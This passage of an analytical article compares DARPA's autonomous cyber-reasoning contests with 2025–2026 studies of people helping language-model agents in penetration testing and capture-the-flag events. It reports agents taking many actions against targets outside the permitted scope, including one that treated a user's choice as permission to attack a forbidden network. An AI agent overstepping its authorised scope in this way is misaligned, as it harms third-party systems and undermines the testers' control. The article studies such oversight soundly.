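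Atlantis had also come close to a much worse failure because of one line of code, which Team Atlanta recalls "nearly destroyed our chances". The line was meant to stop Atlantis from patching harnesses, which in all the earlier tasks could be recognised by the word "fuzz". The team found the mistake during testing, hours after submitting what it thought was its final version and hours before the deadline. If the team had found it a day later, it could only have watched Atlantis run with the mistake for six days.

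### Faults in machines that kept running

After its build errors in the semifinal, 42-b3yond-6ug made stability its main goal. Its mentor, Xinyu Xing, urged the team to use methods it knew would work. According to lkmidas, the practice rounds then exposed one fault after another. One type of fuzzer stopped halfway through a round because its collection of inputs had grown too large to compress and unpack in time. The software that carried messages between components crashed under the load.

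Even so, the bug in how the team's machine submitted patches left it with only 14.2 points for patching. lkmidas, writing about 12 hours before the results, said that the organisers had announced their final rules on duplicate patches around the time of the last practice round. The team then wrote two new components to choose which patches to submit, and finished them so close to the deadline that testing was "a nightmare". The bug was probably in these components, though neither source says so.

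Other faults made a machine miss only one or two flaws. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up 455 megabytes each, enough to fill some machines' disks or exhaust their memory. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d showed up only with a sanitizer that checks for arithmetic errors, but most machines relied on one that checks for memory errors. Only Trail of Bits' machine handled it correctly. One systemd flaw caused a crash only the second time the program ran. The organisers repeated each test 100 times by default, but some machines tried a PoV once and discarded it when it didn't cause a crash.

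A person with access to the machines could have fixed some of these faults much more easily than others. The table lists the likely repairs and compares them with DARPA's rulings for the 2015 qualifying event. Those rulings allowed maintenance by anyone who had not studied the challenge programs. The comparison is an inference, since the rulings did not apply in 2025.

| Fault in 2025 | Likely repair | Under the 2015 rulings |
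|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' and Theori's machines stopped | Restart the machine, if the cause was temporary | Allowed |
| Wireshark filled the disks | Delete files or add storage | Probably allowed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug's machine failed to submit patches properly | Correct the machine's code | Allowed if its own code and logs revealed the bug |
| Lacrosse's machine kept proving the same flaw | Improve how it grouped crashes, then restart it | Allowed on the same condition |
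| Machines used the wrong sanitizer for dav1d | Add the right one | Banned if the person chose it by studying dav1d |
| Machines discarded a valid systemd PoV | Run each PoV more than once | Banned if the person found the problem by testing the PoV |

Access would not have helped with a fault that nobody noticed. In the 2015 qualifying event, Trail of Bits could have restarted its machine at any time. It had been so worried about an outage that it ran three copies in different parts of the United States and rented 297 cloud computers, when 17 would have been enough. Nothing crashed, but the team's own tools underestimated the extra processor time its patches used. They measured 33% for its worst patching method, while DARPA measured 76%. The machine calculated its own score as 106, enough for second place, but its real score was 21.36, and it came ninth. DARPA had kept its measuring tools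 secret, so the team had no reason to intervene.

### Ability and reliability

These breakdowns make it hard to tell from the final scores how well a machine could analyse software. Zhang and colleagues consider the Java scores more trustworthy because all but one of the planted Java flaws came in the first two phases, when most machines were still running. They therefore credit Theori's machine, which earned 31.6 points for Java PoVs, with the strongest ability to find flaws. But Atlantis earned 27.0 despite missing both Apache POI tasks, and three more PoVs could have put it ahead, so even the Java scores partly reflect reliability.

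Zhang and colleagues claim that a machine reliably applying basic techniques would have finished in the top three. A rough calculation suggests that this depends on how early it submitted its work. The calculation assumes that the machine found the 34 flaws that ordinary fuzzing found in the laboratory and patched 18 of them, about half, in line with Claude Code's overall success rate there. If it submitted everything a quarter of the way through each task and paired the patches correctly, it would have earned about 217 points, just enough for third place. If it submitted everything at the halfway point, it would have earned about 186 and come fourth.

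The claim is reasonable but leaves little room for error. Claude Code may have done better than average on flaws that were easy to find, which would raise the total. But a real machine would have had none of the fuzzer's laboratory advantages.

The same paper goes further and calls robust integration, not technique, "the real bottleneck". *OSS-CRS* repeats the conclusion, but several people worked on both papers, so its support is not independent. Integration was clearly a large part of the problem, but not all of it, because both the machines and the laboratory fuzzer failed on seven planted flaws, and many patches that passed every automatic test were wrong.

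### Would a restart have changed the standings?

A restart could not have changed the winner. A planted flaw was worth at most 12 points, or 16 if the organisers also sent a correct SARIF report about it. Including points for false reports, a perfect machine could have scored about 123 points from the tasks released after the third phase and 111 from those after the fourth. Team Atlanta beat Trail of Bits by 173 points and Theori by 182, so neither could have caught up. The maximum scores leave out undiscovered zero-days, but all 25 zero-days the machines found came from the second and third phases.

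Restarts could have changed who finished second, because a single flaw could be worth more than the gap between Theori and Trail of Bits. If only Theori had restarted its machine, one more flaw might have moved it into second place and earned it another $1.5 million. Of the eight flaws that remained, six were in Wireshark, where Theori's machine may have had problems even while it was running, and two were in different projects. If only Trail of Bits had restarted its machine, it would have stayed in second place. If both teams had restarted, either could have finished second.

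The published results do not show whether a restarted machine would have kept working, how many of the remaining flaws it would have found, or whether a burst of bad patches would have cancelled out the gain, which was a real danger for Theori.

Fixing 42-b3yond-6ug's bug might have mattered more than restarting any machine. The team finished sixth, 105.7 points behind Theori. About 15 more correct patches, submitted halfway through and paired with PoVs, would have closed that gap. That is plausible because the machine had 41 accurate PoVs but only three accurate patches. But nobody has reported how many good patches the bug held back, and someone would have had to find and fix it during the round.

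Zhang and colleagues may somewhat overstate how much of the final depended on keeping a system running. They write that many of the easier flaws, including those in shadowsocks and systemd, came in the third phase or later, but their own tables put both projects in the second phase. The tables also put 47 of the 63 flaws in the first two phases, before either Trail of Bits' or Theori's machine had stopped. Team Atlanta must also have gained at least 50 points of its lead over Trail of Bits before Trail of Bits' machine failed.

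### Reliability as part of autonomy

All these calculations treat a breakdown as bad luck that hid a machine's real ability. Walker took the opposite view when explaining why DARPA had left Mayhem alone. Walker said the rule of full autonomy meant DARPA had to let Mayhem be an autonomous system, and "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail".

The teams also designed their machines to be reliable. Team Shellphish spent the last months before the 2016 final making its machine "resilient to failure", which left less time for academic research. The team explains that the component that assigned work could crash and restart without stopping jobs already under way. lkmidas describes a similar precaution in Atlantis, which had three separate systems for finding flaws so that if one failed, the others might finish the job. *OSS-CRS* lists recovery from a failed stage among a CRS's basic requirements.

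This is the better view for anyone who wants to leave a machine running unattended, since no expert will be there to notice that it has stopped. But someone choosing a tool for a staffed security team should care less about a crash that a colleague could fix in five minutes and more about which flaws the tool can find and fix while it is working, which the contest scores measure poorly.

Ordinary software can also do some of an operator's work. A watchdog is a small program that restarts another program when it crashes. One might have revived a machine that had shut down completely, but it would have missed Mayhem's failure, because Mayhem was still running and using plenty of power. To catch that failure, the watchdog would have had to check whether the game server was accepting Mayhem's submissions.

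## What do studies of language-model agents show when people may help?

Neither DARPA final shows how much a helper would have added, because nobody ran the same machines with help. Since 2025 several groups have let people work alongside language-model agents on similar tasks, but most wanted to know how much the AI helps the person. DARPA's ban raises the question of how much a person helps the AI, which a study can answer only by running the AI both alone and with a helper and keeping everything else the same.

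The 2017 experiment with Mechanical Phish came close to this. Evidence on language-model agents is patchier, and the study with the most suitable design includes only one unassisted run.

### Penetration testers with and without an agent

In penetration testing, people attack an organisation's systems with its permission and report what they find. For *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave 40 participants eight hours each to attack identical copies of a network. They paired the participants, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to use the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other person could not use a language model. The researchers also ran the same agent once by itself, with the same target and testing budget.

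Part of the network could be reached from outside. An attacker could reach the rest only by first taking over something in that part. Experts gave each proven finding between 1 and 8 points, depending on its severity. The table's averages for actions outside the permitted scope are calculated from the published totals.

| Measure | People alone (20) | People with the agent (20) | Agent alone (1 run) |
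|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding on the internal networks | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Average number of actions outside the permitted scope | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

The agent clearly helped the people. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person who had it scored higher, although someone working without it got the highest score, 158.

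Whether the people helped the agent depends on the measure. In its only run without human help, the agent scored higher than the average assisted person but did not get into the internal networks, while 13 of the 20 assisted people did. One run is too few to support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that collaboration makes deep penetration much more common than it is with an autonomous agent. Seven of the assisted people also failed to get in, so an agent that was just as likely to succeed as they were would still fail a single run about 35% of the time.

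The records of the runs are more persuasive, because they show what the helpers did. Twelve of the 13 people who got in did so through the same application, GoFinance. Without human help, the agent kept working on another application, SeaCMS, and collecting findings that did not get it in. One participant also began with SeaCMS, but told the agent to switch to GoFinance when progress stalled, and the agent then reached the internal networks.

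The researchers counted 1,131 interventions, about 57 per person, or one every eight and a half minutes. In nearly half of them, people told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth they restricted or stopped it. Fewer than 4% corrected a mistake. About two thirds of the interventions left the agent on the path it was already following. People who intervened more often tended to score higher, but that may be partly because they had more to decide when a run was going well.

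Part of the value of human help came from doubting the agent. When the agent told one participant that it had run out of ways to attack, the participant told it to keep looking, and it broke in. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

People were much less useful for keeping the agent within the permitted scope. Fifteen of the 20 assisted runs included actions against targets outside that scope, compared with two of the 20 runs without the agent. Four people accounted for 87% of these actions in the assisted runs. In one run, the agent proposed testing a forbidden network as one of several options, the participant picked it, and the agent treated that choice as permission. DARPA did not have to rely on anyone's attention to prevent this, because the network in its finals limited what a machine could reach.

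### Helping an agent after it has failed

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, tested agents on the 17 new challenges of a 24-hour university capture-the-flag contest. The best was a proprietary agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had up to three attempts at each challenge, with budgets of $3, $5 and $10. Without human help, it solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. This cost about $95.

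The agent's developers then went back to the five challenges it had failed. This time they watched it work and stepped in when they thought it needed help. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, a score that would have won the contest.

One of the two was a program that opened a window and asked for a password. It would not start because the agent's computer had no display, and the agent used up its budget trying to run it. A person with reverse-engineering experience told the agent to study the code instead. The person also supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading, and later prompted it to look at more of the code. Under DARPA's 2015 rulings, supplying the password list might have counted as maintenance, but the advice about the program would have been banned.

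Tang and colleagues do not compare this with a fourth attempt without help, so some of the gain could be luck. If the agent had a one in five chance of solving each challenge on another try, it would have solved at least two of the five about 26% of the time. With a one in ten chance, the figure would be about 8%. The agent had already failed each challenge up to three times, so its chances were probably low, and another attempt would not have given it a display. The help therefore probably mattered, at least for the challenge where it lacked a display. But the helpers had built the agent and knew its weaknesses. They also worked only on its failures, so the test could not show whether their help would have spoiled any of its successes.

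In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues tested ARTEMIS, an agent they built in which one model supervises others, against ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 computers. A version that used several companies' models came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. A member of the research team watched every agent run, but only to stop it if it did something dangerous.

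The researchers picked four flaws that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They asked a version of ARTEMIS running on OpenAI's GPT-5 to find each one, with one attempt of up to two hours at each of five hint levels. According to the paper's table, it found three flaws with the most detailed hint, two with a medium hint, two with a low one, none with general information, and one when told only which computer to look at. The paper's text differs from the table on one flaw, a remote console that gave control of Windows machines. According to the text, ARTEMIS found it only with the medium and most detailed hints.

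Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent's main difficulty was recognising a flaw, and that it could exploit one once it knew what to look for. That fits the GoFinance case, where the agent could do the work once someone had pointed it at the right target. But the agent found one flaw with a weak hint and missed it with a stronger one, which suggests that chance played a large part in the results. The study also never truly tested the agent without help, because even the weakest hint narrowed the search from 8,000 computers to one.

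The hints came from people who already knew the answers, so the hints were more like the code change in a delta scan than advice from a colleague, who would often have been wrong.

### Contests in which teams chose their own method

The student event CSAW also holds a capture-the-flag contest for language models. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the entries in 2023 came from people working with a model, and all the entries in 2024 came from agents. In 2025, teams on the main track could use either approach and had ten days for 16 challenges.

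Seventeen teams that talked to a model and ran the tools themselves solved 2.7 challenges on average. Two teams that left an agent to work alone averaged 5.5, and three that used an agent but stepped in when it got stuck averaged 7.7.

The first group's low score is weak evidence about what happens when a person helps an agent, because those people were mostly doing by hand what an agent does automatically. The comparison relevant to DARPA's ban, between 5.5 and 7.7, is based on five teams. Those teams had built different systems, and the ones that combined an agent with human help may have been more skilled. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are small and that teams may have differed in experience and effort.

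The averages also leave out every team that solved nothing. Of the 38 teams that took part, only 22 solved at least one challenge with an acceptable record of how they did it. If teams using one method were more likely to solve nothing, the averages make that method look better than it was.

The two agents working alone solved none of the three reverse-engineering challenges, while the teams that helped their agents solved 44% on average. Tang and colleagues also found that reverse engineering was the one category in which human teams did better than agents, and their example of a successful rescue came from that category. On web challenges, however, the CSAW agents did better alone (50%) than with help (33%). With so few teams, one more or one fewer solution would change these percentages a lot.

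A larger contest had no unassisted agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event in which 120 teams used AI agents under human oversight and 958 teams used no AI. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the others. The AI teams' advantage in solve rate fell from 3.2 times across all participants to 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. The organiser's own report, Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, adds that elite AI teams were 4.1 times as fast. These figures compare teams with and without AI, so they don't measure how much human oversight helped the agents.

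### When the person is the bottleneck

The largest trial found that AI access made little difference. The research organisation RAND ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). RAND randomly gave half of 157 participants access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked everyone to carry out multi-stage attacks. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Half of those with access had a model refuse a request.

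RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person directing it gave simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge.

Some people in the first trial may have held the AI back, but the results don't establish this, because RAND also changed the models and the tools. The later trial used newer models and Claude Code, which can run commands itself, while the earlier participants had used chatbots. Nobody tested the 2025 models on the challenges with the same tools and no human help.

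The agent also had some human help, because someone occasionally had to deal with a hung process. DARPA would have allowed this in the 2015 qualifying event but not in either final.

Tang and colleagues observed more directly how people can slow the work down. They gave 41 contestants a chat assistant with the same Claude models that the agents used, and read the conversations. Many contestants had said beforehand that they would check the AI's suggestions before running them, but they rejected fewer than 1% and typically pasted the output back within 23 seconds. Someone who does only this is passing messages between the model and the computer, which an agent does faster. Contestants with little experience using AI succeeded in 27% of their tasks, compared with 62% for those with more.

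An agent working with a person can do worse than it would alone if the person insists on doing the agent's job. The useful helpers in these studies let the agent work and stepped in to redirect it, and they needed some idea of a better approach.

### What people did when Atlantis left the contest

Outside the competitions, people may help these systems. The developers of the *OSS-CRS* software spent more than eight person-days adapting the three parts of Atlantis that search for bugs before using them to find the ten new bugs in eight projects.

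The researchers also chose the projects, all of which already had harnesses and build instructions from OSS-Fuzz. They gave each project 24 hours on half of a 32-core computer, with up to $50 of model use. The system then searched for bugs, wrote patches and tested them, and the researchers report no interventions during that time. Afterwards they read every patch before sending it to the project's maintainers. By early 2026, when the researchers wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed a fourth and not yet responded about the other six.

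This division of labour is much like the contest's, with people working before and after the run. The language models cost at most $400, or $40 for each of the ten bugs, excluding computing and all human work. The study had no comparison group in which people helped during the run, so we can't tell whether their help would have led to more bugs being found.

The final human review may be the hardest part to remove. *OSS-CRS* notes that the curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed the people who had to check them. The penetration-testing study had a milder form of the same problem. People with an agent submitted 411 possible findings for experts to check, and the experts rejected about a quarter. People without an agent submitted 139, and the experts rejected about a fifth.

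### Why the results can't be subtracted

The table compares the two DARPA finals with the later studies and contests.

| Event or study | Who could act during the run | When they could act | Records | Basis of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | Referees only | After a catastrophic failure | Submissions, scores and referees' log | Working programs, defence and attacks over 96 rounds |
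| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | Nobody on a team | Never | Submissions and telemetry | PoVs, patches, SARIF verdicts and bundles, adjusted for speed and accuracy |
| Yu and colleagues, assisted arm | One tester | Throughout the eight hours | Screen recordings, agent logs and 1,131 classified interventions | Number and severity of findings |
| Tang and colleagues, five failed challenges | The agent's developers | At any point in a new attempt | Agent's steps, with one rescue described in detail | Challenges solved |
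| Lin and colleagues, hint trial | Nobody, apart from safety monitors | Hints came before each attempt | Hint level and number of submissions | Whether the agent found a chosen flaw |
| Xi and colleagues, main track | Team members, unless they chose full autonomy | Throughout the ten days | Conversations and agents' steps | Challenges solved |
| Sperisen and colleagues | The person running the agent | When a process hung | Time and cost | Challenges solved |
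| *OSS-CRS* | Nobody, as far as the researchers report | Before and after each 24-hour run | Bugs, patches and maintainers' responses | New bugs found |

Subtracting a contest result from an assisted one does not measure the value of human help. The machines in the 2025 final found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%), while the agent in Tang and colleagues' study solved 14 of 17 challenges (82%) with its developers' help. Subtracting the first figure from the second would absurdly imply that human help made results worse by about three percentage points.

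The two numbers are not directly comparable. DARPA's figure combines the results of seven machines with far larger budgets, while the other comes from one agent that had spent about $95 before its developers stepped in. Finding a flaw somewhere in Wireshark is also a different task from solving a puzzle designed to be solvable within a day. No system took both tests, so there is no way to correct for these differences.

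Points are even less suitable than percentages for measuring the effect of human help. In the 2025 final, late patches earned fewer points, so a helper who made a machine slower but more careful could have increased the number of flaws it fixed and still lowered its score. In 2016, an idle machine could have come third, so a helper who got a stopped machine working again might have gained it very little.

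Even perfect conversions would not give human help a single value, because its value depends on what the machine lacks. The amateurs who helped Mechanical Phish added nothing on programs that people could not follow. A restart could have helped Theori's machine a lot in 2025, but it would have done nothing for a machine that was still running. As agents improve, some kinds of help will stop mattering, so a figure measured with one year's models may be wrong the next.

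### An experiment that would measure the help

A proper experiment would run the same machines on the same tasks with the same budgets, and vary only what people may do. The code of all seven 2025 finalists is public, so researchers could start with those machines. They would have to freeze each machine's code and use the same language models in every run.

Two experimental arms would be enough to measure the effect of human help in general. Three would be better, because restarting a machine is very different from solving problems for it. DARPA's 2015 rulings already distinguish between the two.

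| Arm | What a person may do during the run |
|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing |
| Maintenance | Restart the machine, add storage or fix its code, without looking at the challenge |
| Full help | All of that, and also study the challenge, suggest inputs, choose targets and reject patches |

Comparing the first two arms would show how much breakdowns hurt performance, and comparing the last two would show how much a person's reasoning helps.

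The tasks would have to be new, since DARPA is publishing the 2025 challenges and newer models may have trained on them. Each target would also need a complete reset between runs, because when RAND tested its agents, one model used progress that another model had made earlier on the same target.

If a helper restarts a search, the machine gets another chance to succeed by luck, so the machines in the other arms should get an automatic restart at a similar point. Any model use a helper triggers should count against the machine's normal budget. The researchers would record the helper's time separately, because a gain that takes ten minutes of an expert's attention is worth much more than one that takes six hours.

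Yu and colleagues have already shown how to log human help. They had two experts independently classify each intervention by its purpose, such as steering or correcting the agent, and by what the agent did next. A log for this experiment should also note what the helper had seen beforehand, because that determines whether the help counts as maintenance or reasoning. Another useful rule, from CSAW's organisers, was to give no credit for a correct answer if the records did not show how the team had reached it.

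The main result could be the share of runs that end with a correct patch, as judged by experts who don't know which arm it came from. The average effect of help is then

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(H_i - A_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of pairings of a machine with a task, $H_i$ is the share of assisted runs that succeed for pairing $i$, and $A_i$ is the share of unassisted runs that succeed. Researchers should publish the separate differences as well, because an average of zero could hide tasks on which help did a lot of good and others on which it did harm.

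The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Tang and colleagues had five tasks, and Lin and colleagues had four. If machines working alone succeed half the time and help raises this to 60%, researchers would need about 385 independent runs in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If help raises it to 70%, about 90 per arm would be enough. At the $50 limit used in *OSS-CRS*, two arms of 385 runs would cost at most $38,500 in model use, but finding and paying hundreds of helpers, or a few for hundreds of sessions, would probably cost far more.

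The helpers should include both professionals and novices, assigned at random, and nobody should see the same task twice. They would also need a way to send suggestions to the machine. *OSS-CRS* already lets machines exchange inputs, patches and reports of possible bugs as files. Helpers could probably send their suggestions the same way, which would make them easy to log.

This would still measure the effect of help on machines built to work without it. A machine designed to recognise when it is stuck and ask a person, as the later version of Mechanical Phish did, might benefit considerably more from help.
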